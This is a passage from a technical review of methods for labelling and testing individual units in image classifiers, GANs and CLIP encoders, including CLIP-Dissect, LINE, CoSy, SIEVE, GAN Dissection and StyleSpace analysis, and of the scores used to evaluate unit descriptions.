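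*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) labels a unit using its activations on every photograph in a collection, rather than on a handful. It uses CLIP to compute a vector $I_i$ for each photograph and a vector $T_j$ for each word in a list. The product $P_{ij} = I_i \cdot T_j$ measures how well word $j$ fits photograph $i$. The method also records the unit's average activation on each photograph, then chooses as the label the word whose scores across the photographs best match those activations. Because the scores come from CLIP, no one has to label the photographs or outline anything in them.

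The obvious way to compare the two lists of numbers is cosine similarity, but it performed poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to photographs that hardly activate the unit. Oikarinen and Weng obtained better labels with a softened version of MILAN's criterion:

$$\log \prod_x \bigl[1 + p(x \in B)\,(p(t \mid x) - 1)\bigr] - \lambda \log p(t)$$

where $B$ is the set of images that strongly activate the unit and $p(t \mid x)$ is the probability of word $t$ for image $x$ according to CLIP. An image that certainly belongs to $B$ contributes the factor $p(t \mid x)$. An image that certainly doesn't contributes a factor of 1, which changes nothing, and images in between count in part. For the invented grass unit, the label would depend on how fast $p(x \in B)$ falls between the dogs on lawns and the empty lawns. If the empty lawns keep a reasonable weight, "dog" fits them badly and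 "grass" should win.

The correct description of a unit in a classifier's output layer is the name of its class, so these units can be used to test description methods. In a scene classifier, 267 of the class names are also in Broden. When both methods chose from Broden's vocabulary, CLIP-Dissect found the exact name for 58% of the 267 units and Network Dissection for 44%, although only Network Dissection could use Broden's outlines. Hidden units have no class name to compare with, so Oikarinen and Weng inspected 500 randomly chosen units and judged the description a good match for 65.5% of them. CLIP-Dissect labelled all the units in five layers of ResNet-50 in four minutes.

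CLIP-Dissect still chooses from a list, by default the 20,000 most common English words. Anyone can extend the list without labelling new images, but the quality of the labels depends heavily on which words it contains. For the output units of an ImageNet classifier, Oikarinen and Weng measured the similarity between label and class name in a sentence-embedding space. The similarity was 0.42 with a list of 3,000 words, 0.53 with 20,000 words and 0.97 with the class names themselves. Most of the error for these units therefore came from missing words rather than poor matching.

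### Experiments on the unit: MAIA and LINE

MILAN and CLIP-Dissect can only use the photographs in a dataset. If nearly every dog in those photographs stands on grass, matching cannot show whether a unit responds to dogs or to grass. A person would want to see how the unit responds to a dog on a sofa and to an empty lawn.

MAIA, which Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues introduced in 2024, automates this kind of experiment. Ji and colleagues describe it as an agent built on a multimodal model that combines software tools and runs repeated experiments on a unit. Its tools can select images that activate the unit, generate new images and edit existing ones (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026, *LINE*). For the invented unit, such an agent could erase the dog from a picture and see activation drop from 9 to 6, then erase the grass instead and see it drop from 9 to 3. Zaigrajew and colleagues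 object that MAIA and its open-source counterpart OpenMAIA are complex systems whose workings are hard to follow, and they propose a simpler loop.

LINE first measures the unit's response to ImageNet's 1,000 classes and builds a scoreboard from the five highest-scoring classes and five random ones. A language model (Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters) uses the scoreboard to propose a new concept. An image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, generates five pictures of the concept, and the unit's mean activation on these pictures becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a summary of the three best concepts, which LINE scores in the same way. The concept with the highest score becomes the label.

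For one unit in a ResNet-50 scene classifier, the initial labels were "pool table" (0.88), "dumbbell" (0.72) and "barbell" (0.62). The language model then suggested "parallel bars" (0.35), "flat surface" (0.11) and, in the third round, "weightlifting" (1.46). The other seven rounds found nothing better, partly because the model proposed "dumbbell" and "barbell" again. It also kept suggesting labels related to weights and none related to pool tables. If the unit responds to both gyms and pool tables, the final label covers only half of its behaviour. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that LINE can miss the other meanings of a polysemantic unit in this way.

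LINE needs only the unit's activations. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) also searches for prompts that produce images that activate chosen units, but it uses gradients, so it needs access to the network's internals.

Because LINE favors labels with the highest mean activation, it will tend to choose labels that are too narrow. For the invented unit, pictures of "dog on grass" would score 9 and pictures of "grass" only 6. LINE would then choose "dog on grass", which fits just 40 of the 240 photographs that activate the unit.

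Zaigrajew and colleagues also tested some labels by removing the named object from real photographs. They took photographs that strongly activated units in the ResNet-50 scene classifier and instructed an image-editing model to remove the object. When the model removed a volcano or a steam train, the activation of the corresponding unit fell nearly to zero. Removing or altering a barometer reduced the activation of its unit.

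This is better evidence than a gallery of top images, since the rest of the scene is supposed to stay the same. However, the editing model often changed unrelated parts of the photograph and sometimes left the object in place, and one edit raised the activation. Some edited images also had a different resolution, which Zaigrajew and colleagues suspect can lower activations by itself, so they inspected the edits by hand. Removing an unrelated object from the same photographs would show how much of the drop comes from editing alone.

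### Human ratings and generated pictures

The most common way to check a description is to show people the unit's top images and ask whether the description fits them. As Oikarinen and colleagues point out, this measures only how many of the strongly activating images contain the concept. No description can fail this check for being too broad. For the invented unit, "dog", "grass", "animal" and "outdoors" would each fit all ten images. The ratings in *Network Dissection* were close to this kind of check, so they could not have revealed labels that were too broad.

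*CoSy* reverses the direction of the test. Its authors give the description to Stable Diffusion XL as a prompt, run the generated pictures through the network and compare the unit's activations with those on ordinary photographs. If $A_0$ contains the activations on $n$ ordinary photographs and $A_1$ those on $m$ generated pictures, the two scores are

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{a \in A_0}\sum_{b \in A_1} \mathbb{1}[a < b] \qquad\qquad \mathrm{MAD} = \frac{\mathrm{mean}(A_1) - \mathrm{mean}(A_0)}{\mathrm{sd}(A_0)}$$

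AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a picture generated from the description activates the unit more than an ordinary photograph does, so 0.5 means that the description is no better than a random one. MAD (mean activation difference) measures how much more the generated pictures activate the unit on average, in standard deviations.

To check the method itself, the researchers used output units of four ImageNet networks. The correct class names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and randomly chosen names had 0.44 to 0.49. They then compared three ways of describing hidden units near the end of six networks:

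| Method | How it chooses a description | Lowest and highest average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| MILAN | Captions the top image regions | 0.44–0.65 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Matches activations to CLIP's scores for words | 0.78–0.95 |
| INVERT | Picks the dataset label that the unit's activation separates best | 0.73–0.96 |

MILAN did hardly better than chance, but the test may be unfair to it because an image generator can't reliably draw some of its descriptions, such as "white areas" and "nothing". INVERT has an advantage because it already chooses its labels by AUC. All the methods did worse on earlier layers, where units respond to simpler patterns that are harder to name.

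Zaigrajew and colleagues used the same test for LINE, on 100 units from each of six networks. LINE's average AUC was 0.95, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.82 for INVERT and 0.76 for Describe-and-Dissect, which captions crops of the top images and has a language model summarise the captions. LINE's language model generated the winning label for a quarter of the units. Without the loop, the best starting concept for each unit already had an average AUC of 0.90.

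LINE's lead over CLIP-Dissect also depends on the vocabulary. LINE starts from ImageNet's class names. *CoSy* added the names of the dataset's classes to CLIP-Dissect's word list, but Zaigrajew and colleagues removed them. For ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, LINE scored 0.97, while CLIP-Dissect scored 0.95 with the class names and 0.87 without them. Most of LINE's lead on this network may therefore come from the class names, although the two studies sampled different units. The lead is much larger on a vision transformer, where LINE scored 0.94 and CLIP-Dissect scored 0.78 with class names.

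LINE and the test also use the same image generator. When Zaigrajew and colleagues switched LINE to a different one, FLUX, its AUC fell to 0.93, still well above the other methods' scores.

### Which scores notice a wrong description

A score is only useful if it falls when the description gets worse. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores for this property on units and concepts, knowing which images contained each concept. In the missing-labels test, they deleted a random half of the concept's labels, as if the description had become too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they added the label to random other images until the concept had twice as many labels, as if the description had become too broad. A score passed if it dropped for more than 90% of units in both tests, on real units and on simulated ones that matched a concept perfectly.

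In a second experiment, they tested how well each score ranked correct descriptions of units with a known function above incorrect ones. A perfect ranking gets 1 and a random ranking gets about 0.

| Score | Real units with a drop, missing labels | Real units with a drop, extra labels | Ranking of correct descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of active images with the concept (recall) | 98.7% | 0% | 0.67 |
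| Share of concept images that activate the unit (precision) | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| AUC as in *CoSy* | 52.8% | 100.0% | 0.76 |
| MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% | 0.70 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |

"Recall" and "precision" here measure how well the description predicts when the unit will be active. Only five scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the closely related F1-score, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Both of *CoSy*'s scores failed, as did the usual human rating, which amounts to recall.

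Scores fail mostly because concepts are rare. Suppose a unit has activation 1 on the 10 images in a set of 10,000 that show a steam train, and 0 on all the others. The difference in mean activation between labelled and unlabelled images is 1. If we delete five of the ten labels, the mean over the labelled images is still 1, and the mean over the other 9,995 rises only to 0.0005. The difference is still 0.9995, although the labels now miss half of the steam train images, while IoU falls from 1 to 0.5.

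Tests with generated pictures inherently have this weakness, because a prompt labels only the pictures made from it, and ordinary photographs that contain the same concept count as not containing it. Common backgrounds can make the problem worse. If half of the generated dogs stand on grass, the invented unit's mean activation for "dog" is (9 + 3)/2 = 6, the same as for pictures of grass without dogs. MAD then gives the two descriptions the same score, although their IoUs are 0.13 and 1.

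Zaigrajew and colleagues knew of these results and also measured correlation. They used SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to score how well each description fits each photograph in a dataset, and compared these scores with the unit's activations. LINE again had the highest average correlation, but it was only 0.047, followed by Describe-and-Dissect at 0.041 and the other two methods at 0.024. At a correlation of 0.047, the scores account for about 0.2% of the variation in a unit's activity.

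The low values may be partly due to SigLIP, and a concept that appears in few photographs can't explain much variation among the rest. But they contrast sharply with the AUC of 0.95. The descriptions name things that activate the units but hardly predict how the units respond across a normal collection of photographs. The search loop made almost no difference by this measure, since LINE's starting concepts alone reached 0.045.

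### Near misses and verified descriptions

Comparing a concept with random photographs is also a weak test because a merely related concept can score well. If a unit responds to golden retrievers, pictures of a corgi will probably activate it more than pictures of furniture do, and "corgi" will get a good score. Hoang and colleagues therefore compare each concept with its close neighbours. A language model names a broader category for the concept and five other members of that category. It also writes pairs of captions, one mentioning the concept and the other a neighbour. An image generator turns these into 50 pictures of the concept and 50 of its neighbours, and the score is the share of pairs in which the concept's picture activates the unit more. For a CLIP unit with the description "nfl team merchandise", where the neighbours included tennis merchandise, the score was 0.984.

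This comparison would help with the invented unit. Suppose half of the generated dogs and half of the generated cats are on grass. The dogs' activations are then 9 or 3 and the cats' are 6 or 0, so the dog's activation is higher in three out of four pairs, and "dog" scores 0.75. Pictures of grass would always activate the unit more than pictures of sand or gravel, so "grass" scores 1, whereas the mean activations for the two concepts had been equal. The scores depend on which neighbours the language model chooses. Hoang and colleagues found that it sometimes picked too broad a category, or a neighbour that overlapped with the concept, such as "rectangles" for "lines".

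Ji and colleagues' method, SIEVE, makes the check part of the labelling process. It first sets aside units without a clear preference, by requiring the 99th percentile of a unit's activations to be at least about ten times the median. For each remaining unit it crops the 20 top images to their most active region and sorts the crops into clusters, so that a unit with two meanings can receive two descriptions. CLIP suggests two concepts for each cluster. Stable Diffusion then draws each concept, and the activation rate is the share of these pictures that activate the unit more than 99% of ordinary photographs do:

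$$\mathrm{AR} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \mathbb{1}[a(x) > T]$$

where $D$ is the set of generated pictures, $a(x)$ the unit's activation and $T$ the threshold. SIEVE discards concepts whose rate is below the initial average and then computes the average again for the rest.

SIEVE averaged 86% for ResNet-50, compared with 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect and 46.1% for MILAN. Without the final check, which discards concepts, SIEVE reached 72.9%, so the check accounts for roughly half of its lead over CLIP-Dissect. Some of the rest probably comes from setting aside the units that are hardest to describe. This may suit a user who wants a few trustworthy descriptions, but the 86% doesn't apply to an average unit.

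The activation rate is a form of precision, so it favours narrow descriptions. With the invented unit's cut-off of 5, "dog on grass" and "grass" would both get 100%, even though "dog on grass" doesn't fit most of the photographs that activate the unit. The rate also depends on what images the generator can produce. For a network trained on satellite images, which look quite different from the generator's pictures, SIEVE's average was 75.5% and CLIP-Dissect's was 43.2%.

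All these tests change the picture and observe the unit, so they don't show how the unit affects the model's output. Ji and colleagues tested that effect for a few units. When they removed unit 39 of ResNet-50, which responds mainly to cats' eyes, accuracy fell mostly for cat classes.

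## Units that draw objects in generative adversarial networks

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), a philosophical critique, argues that labeling a unit through dissection doesn't show what role it plays in the network. Image generators are convenient for studying that role because the effect of changing a unit is visible in the picture.

*Interpreting Generative Adversarial Networks for Interactive Image Generation* (2021), a review, lists *GAN Dissection* among the earliest methods for interpreting generators. In that 2018 paper, Bau and colleagues studied Progressive GANs, each trained on photographs of one type of scene, such as churches, kitchens or conference rooms. The output $r$ of any layer contains everything the later layers need to draw the picture. If the picture has a tree on the left, for example, $r$ must contain that information. To learn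 how $r$ encodes the tree, the researchers looked for a set of units $U$ such that the tree depends mainly on those units and hardly at all on the others.

### A threshold for each unit and concept

As in Network Dissection, the researchers enlarge a unit's feature map, apply a threshold and compute the IoU with an object's outline, which here comes from a segmentation network. But they choose the threshold differently. For unit $u$ and concept $c$, they take the value that makes the unit's active region most informative about the concept:

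$$t_{u,c} = \arg\max_t \frac{I(r_u > t;\; s_c)}{H(r_u > t,\; s_c)}$$

Here $s_c$ is 1 at pixels that the segmentation network assigns to the concept and 0 elsewhere. The mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing whether the unit is active at a pixel reduces uncertainty about whether the pixel shows the concept. The joint entropy $H$ is the total uncertainty about both. The ratio $I/H$ is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. The researchers choose the threshold on a separate set of images so that the choice doesn't inflate the IoU.

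Suppose tables cover 20% of the pixels in a set of dining rooms. With a high threshold, a unit is active on 5% of the pixels, all of them on tables. With a lower threshold, it is active on 20%, three quarters of them on tables. The ratio is 0.14 for the high threshold and 0.25 for the lower one, so the method picks the lower threshold, which gives an IoU of 0.6 instead of 0.25. Under Network Dissection's original rule, the unit's IoU couldn't exceed 0.025, so scores from the two methods are not comparable. In their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues returned to a fixed threshold.

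### Where the object units are

Unit 65 in layer 3 of the dining-room generator matches tables with an IoU of 0.34 over 1,000 generated pictures. The tables vary in colour, material, shape, viewpoint and clutter, so the unit doesn't represent a fixed pattern of pixels. Bau and colleagues found that 31 of the 512 units in that layer match tables or parts of tables. They also found 65 sofa units in layer 4 of a living-room generator.

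The objects that a generator has units for depend on the type of scene it generates. The kitchen generator has units for stoves, cabinets and the legs of tall stools, and the conference-room generator has separate units for people's heads and bodies. What a unit matches also depends on its layer. In a living-room generator with 14 internal convolutional layers, the first layer has almost no object units, apart from two that tend to match the ceiling. Layers 4 to 7 have many units for objects and parts, and the units from layer 10 onwards match materials, edges and colours.

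In 2020, Bau and colleagues found a similar peak in the kitchen generator. Layer 5 has 19 units for whole objects, 41 for parts of objects, six for colours and one for a material. In the classifier VGG-16, by contrast, the last convolutional layer has units for the largest number of different objects. This difference makes sense because a generator outputs pixels rather than a category, as a classifier does.

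Object units become more common as a generator improves. As a bedroom generator trained, both the number of matching units and their average IoU rose. Bau and colleagues also compared versions of the Progressive GAN. Giving the discriminator statistics about a whole batch of pictures made the generated pictures more realistic and increased the number of different objects, parts and materials with a matching unit by more than 40%. Normalising the activations at each position then increased the number of matching units by another 19%.

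### How the labels compare with people's

Bau and colleagues checked the labels for layer 4 of a generator of living-room images. For each of the layer's 512 units, five to nine crowd workers looked at the 20 images that activated it most and described the highlighted patches in one or two words. For 201 units, at least half of the answers used the same word, such as "sofa", "fireplace" or "wicker". The other 311 units, about 61% of the layer, did not reach that level of agreement.

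Dissection gave a confident label, with an IoU above 0.05, to 154 of the 201 units, and 104 of these labels exactly matched the word people had used. Most of the others were close, such as "ottoman" where people wrote "sofa", "painting" for "picture", and "curtain" for "window". The researchers describe these as slight shifts in specificity, which fits "painting" and "picture" better than "curtain" and "window", since a curtain and a window are different objects. Someone who wants to remove one of them needs to know which one the unit draws.

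In a second round, most raters accepted 149 of the 154 labels as accurate. They disagreed with the other five because those units' top pictures differ from their usual behaviour. For example, people called unit 118 a sofa unit because its top 20 pictures mostly highlight sofas. Over 1,000 pictures, however, it is mostly active on ceilings, and dissection labelled it "ceiling".

People agreed on the remaining 47 units, but dissection couldn't label them with confidence. Unit 11 is active on the white bars at the top and bottom of letterboxed pictures, and the segmentation network has no label for them. *AdAM* (2023) used GAN Dissection to study what a church generator keeps when it learns to draw palaces from ten examples. Again, the method couldn't reveal concepts finer than those in the segmentation labels.

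The segmentation network can also label objects that aren't there. An older bedroom generator produced distorted pictures, and the network labeled parts of them as sky, ground and buildings. Bau and colleagues removed these labels by leaving out the units whose most strongly activating pictures looked least realistic.

### Turning units off and on

To measure a causal effect, Bau and colleagues ablate or insert the chosen units and let the later layers $f$ draw the picture:

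$$x_a = f(0,\; r_{\text{rest}}) \qquad\qquad x_i = f(k,\; r_{\text{rest}})$$

In the ablated picture $x_a$ the chosen units are zero. In the picture with insertion, $x_i$, they have the values $k$, which are the units' average activations at places where the generator normally draws the concept. The researchers can do this across the whole feature map or at a single position. The average causal effect (ACE) compares how much of the concept the segmentation network finds in the two pictures:

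$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_a)]$$

The researchers take the averages over random pictures and positions, then divide by the share of pixels that the concept normally covers, so that they can compare rare concepts with common ones.

If trees normally cover 20% of the pixels, and turning a set of units off lowers this to 8% while turning it on raises it to 50%, the difference is 42 percentage points, and dividing that by the normal 20% gives an ACE of 2.1. A set that raises tree coverage to 62% when on but leaves it at 20% when off has the same ACE. A high ACE doesn't guarantee that ablation will remove the object, so the ablation results need to be read separately.

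A single unit has an ACE too, but the counts of matching units suggest why one is rarely enough. Turning off one sofa unit leaves 64 others in the same layer that may be able to draw a sofa. Finding the best set by trial is impossible, since there are more than $10^{35}$ ways to choose 20 units out of 512. The researchers instead give every unit a number $\alpha_u$ between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly they intervene on it:

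$$x'_a = f\bigl((1-\alpha)\odot r\bigr) \qquad x'_i = f\bigl(\alpha \odot k + (1-\alpha)\odot r\bigr)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each unit is multiplied by its own number, and the change applies only at the chosen positions. At $\alpha_u = 0$ the unit keeps its value, and at $\alpha_u = 1$ the intervention replaces it completely. Because the numbers are continuous, gradient descent can adjust all 512 of them together to minimise

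$$-\delta_{\alpha \to c} + \lambda \lVert \alpha \rVert_2$$

where the second term penalises intervening on more units than necessary and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The search starts from each unit's IoU with the concept, divided by the highest IoU of any unit. Half of the positions it practises on contain the concept. The other half don't, but would if every unit were set to $k$. Without this selection, a search for door units in church scenes would spend most of its time on sky and grass. In the final tests, the researchers use the whole picture for ablation and random positions for insertion.

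After the search, they keep the 20 units with the largest $\alpha_u$ and leave the others unchanged. This kind of penalty tends to spread the weight among units with similar effects rather than pick one, so the set is small mainly because of the cut-off. The number 20 is a convention that allows comparisons between objects and generators, and it doesn't mean that the generator uses 20 units per object.

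### Removing people, windows and trees

In the conference-room generator, Bau and colleagues searched for 20 units each for people, curtains, windows, tables and chairs, and measured how ablating (turning off) each set changed 1,000 generated pictures. Ablation removed most of the people, curtains and windows. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared.

The same object can be easy to remove in one type of scene and hard in another. Ablating 20 window units removes windows well from conference rooms, but windows in bedrooms are about as hard to remove as tables and chairs in conference rooms. Some windows only shrink, and others turn into similar-looking things such as paintings. The researchers suggest that the difficulty reflects how far the generator has learned to treat an object as optional, since conference rooms always have chairs and building codes require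 windows in bedrooms.

I find this plausible, but the experiment doesn't exclude a simpler explanation. An object that appears in nearly every picture may have more units that draw it, so ablating 20 would remove a smaller share of them. The researchers could separate the two explanations by ablating every unit that matches chairs and checking whether the chairs remain.

The 2020 study tests causation more cleanly because Bau and colleagues didn't choose the units by their effect. They ranked the units in layer 4 of a church generator by their IoU with trees and ablated the top 20. Across 10,000 pictures, the number of tree pixels fell by 53.3%, while other objects stayed the same and the pictures looked about as realistic as before. So units chosen only for their overlap with trees do, as a group, help to draw them. In the 2018 experiments on the same type of scene, the trees also shrank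 gradually as the researchers ablated more tree units, and ablating any single unit didn't make them vanish.

When a tree disappears, the image shows the walls and windows of the building behind it instead of a hole. Bau and colleagues take this as a sign that the generator had already computed the hidden part of the building and that the tree units covered it up. The picture alone can't show this, because the later layers run again after the ablation and might fill the gap with a wall that $r$ did not describe before.

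### Doors go in buildings, not in the sky

To insert doors, Bau and colleagues found 20 door units in layer 4 of the church generator and set them to their usual door values at one position of the feature map. The map has 8 by 8 positions, each corresponding to a block of 32 by 32 pixels in the finished picture. In five buildings, the same values produced five different doors, each with a size, material and style that suited its building. If there was already a door at that position, it became larger.

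Activating the door units had no effect in most places. Doors appeared readily where the building had a window or bricks, but the researchers couldn't make one appear in the sky or on a tree. In 2020 Bau and colleagues repeated the test at every position in 10,000 pictures, this time setting each unit to its top-1% threshold. Doors were easiest to add at windows, and adding them in trees or the sky was again nearly impossible.

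The researchers followed the signal through the later layers to see where it disappears. The change they made in layer 4 grows until it peaks at layer 12. By layer 14, the effect is larger if the chosen position is near a building than near trees or sky. The later layers thus combine the door units' signal with information about the surroundings, so the door units alone don't determine whether a door appears. Bau and colleagues list as an open question how the later layers suppress the signal.

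These results also made it possible to edit pictures by hand. Bau and colleagues built a painting program in which each brush controls the 20 units that best match a concept. Drawing with the brush activates the units, and erasing sets them to zero. If a user paints a dome over a church steeple, the generator replaces the steeple with a dome and joins it to the roof.

### Units that produce visual errors

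Some units are active when a picture has visible defects. To find them, Bau and colleagues looked at the ten pictures, out of 1,000, that activated each unit most. They took about ten minutes to identify 20 of these "artifact" units among the 512 in layer 4. They then ablated these units and compared 10,000 generated pictures with 50,000 photographs.

| Units ablated | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|
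| None | 43.16 |
| 20 random units | 43.17 |
| 20 units chosen by eye | 27.14 |
| 20 units chosen automatically | 27.6 |
| All 30 units from both lists | 26.1 |

People also preferred the repaired pictures to the originals 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% when 20 random units were turned off instead. The gain therefore depends on which units are turned off. However, the test used pictures in which the artifact units were highly active, so the generator's ordinary output would improve less.

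To choose units automatically, Bau and colleagues generated 200,000 pictures, took the 10,000 that activated each unit most, and computed the FID of that group. The 20 units with the worst scores included 10 of the 20 that people had picked by eye. The two sets repair the pictures about equally well, which suggests that several different sets of units can fix much the same problem.

Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, found mistakes in the automatic choice of units by FID. In a church generator, the unit with the fifth-worst FID was most active on pictures that looked natural. They replaced FID with a form of dissection that uses "defect" as the concept. They labelled 2,000 generated pictures as normal or defective, trained a classifier on them, and outlined the defects with Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions behind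 a classifier's decision. A unit's score is its average IoU with these outlines.

Ablating the 20 highest-scoring units in one layer removed a shadow from a picture of a church but did not fix a hole in a wall or a faulty texture. When the researchers inspected the units manually, they found 15 related to the texture error, some of which were not in the top 20. Ablating these 15 repaired the texture. Each type of defect they identified involved several units in the layer.

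Ablating more units doesn't solve the problem. In one picture, a stain in the corner shrank as the researchers turned off more units, but the trees and the church deteriorated, and FID rose steeply. Some of the units that help draw the stain evidently also help draw the rest of the scene. Tousi and colleagues therefore weaken units instead of silencing them. In each layer up to layer 6, they take the 20% of units with the highest defect scores, rescale the scores to between 0 and 1, and multiply each unit by $0.9\,(1 - \text{score})$.

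| FID of 1,000 defective pictures | Churches | Faces | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without correction | 46.95 | 36.16 | 61.17 |
| Random ablation | 53.43 | 42.10 | 67.46 |
| Units chosen by FID | 40.66 | 44.37 | 48.48 |
| Units chosen by overlap with defects | 32.82 | 35.40 | 44.93 |
| Weakening units in several layers | 23.96 | 34.71 | 40.71 |

Normal pictures from the same generators score 22.37, 29.80 and 29.15, so the corrected churches come close to normal but the corrected bedrooms do not. The FID-based choice made faces worse than leaving them uncorrected. People judged about half of the corrected pictures to be free of defects. Some corrections worked by simplifying the picture, for example by removing a person's glasses when the defect was in the background.

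### What a successful intervention proves

The ablations and insertions show that a set of units controls how much of an object the generator draws, in surroundings where that object can appear. This is a stronger result than a matching label, but it is far from showing that each object has its own unit. For example, the kitchen generator can draw windows while its window unit, 314, is off.

Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, call an intervention faithful if the unmodified generator could also have produced the resulting picture. Forcing a unit to a large value to insert an object may break this condition by saturating the units that depend on it. In the attempt to insert a door in the sky, the later layers received door units at full strength next to sky units, a combination that probably never occurred in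 training. The door may have failed to appear because those layers have learned that doors don't belong in the sky, or just because they do nothing useful with an unfamiliar input.

Besserve and colleagues avoid setting units to arbitrary values by copying values from another picture. They generate two pictures, then generate the first again with some channels in one layer replaced by the same channels from the second. The copied units therefore have values that occur together in a real run of the generator. To decide which channels to copy, the researchers first swap one channel at a time and record how much each pixel changes on average. They then group channels whose maps of changed pixels look alike. The method needs no labels or segmentation network to form these groups.

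In a generator of faces, the channels formed three groups, which mainly affected the background, the face and the hair. When the researchers repeated the grouping on different parts of the data, more than 90% of the channels fell into matching groups, but the agreement dropped considerably with four groups. Copying the face group from one picture to another transferred the person's facial features but kept the second person's hair. In a generator with more layers, the researchers had to copy the same group in two successive layers to get a noticeable effect, so changing a single layer can make a group's effect look smaller than it is.

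They conclude that single neurons may be the wrong level to look for meaning, because the activity of many neurons can be closely linked. Their groups of channels are very coarse, though. The method sorts channels by where they change the picture, which works for portraits because hair and faces are always in roughly the same place. It would have trouble separating trees from buildings in scenes where either can appear anywhere.

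### Single channels in StyleGAN2

The best evidence for control by single units comes from StyleGAN2, a later design. It first turns its random numbers into an intermediate vector of 512 numbers, called $w$. Each layer then uses $w$ to compute one style parameter per channel, which scales that channel's contribution up or down. A style parameter has one value for the whole picture, so changing it is like changing the channel's strength everywhere. In a generator of 1,024 by 1,024 pixel portraits, 6,048 style parameters act on feature maps and another 3,040 act on the steps that convert feature maps into colours.

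Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, looked for style channels that affect one region, such as the hair or the mouth. Instead of checking where a channel is active, they computed the gradient of the picture with respect to its style parameter, which shows which pixels would change if the parameter changed slightly. They kept as many of the most sensitive positions as the region contains and measured the overlap:

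$$\mathrm{OC}_{u,c} = \frac{|(G_u > t_{u,c}) \cap M_c|}{|M_c|^2}$$

where $G_u$ is the gradient map of channel $u$ and $M_c$ is the region that a segmentation network assigns to category $c$. The square in the denominator gives more weight to small regions, where a good overlap is harder to get by chance. A channel counts as locally active if its best match is the same region in most of 1,000 pictures, and at least twice as often as any other region.

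| Generator | Channels acting on feature maps | Locally active |
|---|---|---|
| Portraits | 6,048 | 1,871 (30.9%) |
| Cars | 5,952 | 913 (15.3%) |
| Bedrooms | 5,376 | 421 (7.8%) |

Most of these channels are in the middle layers, like the object units in Progressive GANs. None of the 3,040 colour-conversion channels in the portrait generator is locally active. The differences between the rows may be due as much to the pictures as to the networks, since portraits all have a similar layout while bedrooms vary a lot.

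Some locally active channels have no effect that a person could name. Wu and colleagues inspected the ten most localised channels for each part of a portrait and judged that four to ten of them had a meaningful effect, depending on the part. For the ear, for example, separate channels control its shape, whether it is visible and whether it has an earring.

They also searched in the other direction, from a named attribute to a channel. For each of 26 attributes, such as "gray hair" and "smiling", they took 1,000 pictures with the attribute and looked for style channels whose values were consistently far from usual. They then changed the top 30 channels one at a time. For 16 of the 26 attributes, at least one channel changed the attribute without obviously changing much else. Channel 286 of layer 11, for example, makes hair grey. It altered other attributes less than two earlier editing methods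 did, one of which also added wrinkles.

Channels and concepts don't always correspond one to one. Channel 479 in layer 12 controls both black hair and blond hair, so it is better described as a scale from dark to light than as a unit for either colour. Bangs have eight channels, each producing a different hairstyle, and three of these are also among the four channels for a receding hairline.

Wu and colleagues found no single channel that controlled any of the remaining 10 attributes, including "young", "chubby" and "high cheekbones". These attributes tend to occur with others in the portraits. Youth is linked to wrinkles, glasses and grey hair, each of which has its own channel, so making a face look younger means changing several channels at once. The search also missed single-channel controls for arched and bushy eyebrows, although the gradient method identified one channel for each.

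## Neurons in the image encoders that captioning models use

A captioner's language model receives only the image encoder's vectors, so it can't distinguish two photographs that produce identical vectors. Many captioners use CLIP's image encoder or one built on it, so what CLIP's units detect has some bearing on what these captioners can describe.

The encoder's whole output, rather than any individual unit, limits what a captioner can describe. A captioner can describe horses without a horse unit if the encoder's vectors for horses differ enough from those for cows. The language model can also make up for some weaknesses in the vectors. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala and colleagues, 2025) found that in three vision-language models (models that answer in text about a picture), the language model could largely recover the performance lost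 when CLIP's vectors carried less information about the surrounding picture.

### CLIP units that respond to photographs, drawings and words

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined the image encoders of four CLIP models in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. They concentrated on the last convolutional layer of RN50x4, an enlarged version of ResNet-50. This layer has about 2,560 units.

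They looked at the images in a dataset that activate each unit most, and at the English words that activate it most when printed as pictures. They also used feature visualisation, which adjusts the pixels of an image by gradient steps until the image activates the unit strongly. If a unit responds to several kinds of picture, this tends to produce a jumble or to show only one kind. Goh and colleagues therefore steered the process towards a theme, such as faces or text, by maximising

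$$f(g(x)) + w^\top\bigl(g(x) \odot \nabla f(g(x))\bigr)$$

Here $g$ computes a lower layer's activations from the image $x$, and $f$ computes the unit's activation from those. The weights $w$ come from a linear classifier that separates pictures of the theme from ordinary pictures. The second term rewards images that activate the unit through lower-layer activity typical of the theme.

Unit 244 responds to photographs of spiders and people dressed as Spider-Man, comic-book drawings of the character, and pictures of the word "spider". An older image classifier, Inception v1, has a unit that responds to people's faces but hardly at all to drawn faces or text. Goh and colleagues also looked at an early version of CLIP that had learned to predict captions word by word, as a captioner does, and found its units "pretty similar", though they give no measurements.

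In a random sample of 50 units, 76% were judged interpretable, 18% polysemantic with recognisable parts, and 6% unexplained. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval for the interpretable share is wide, from 64% to 88%.

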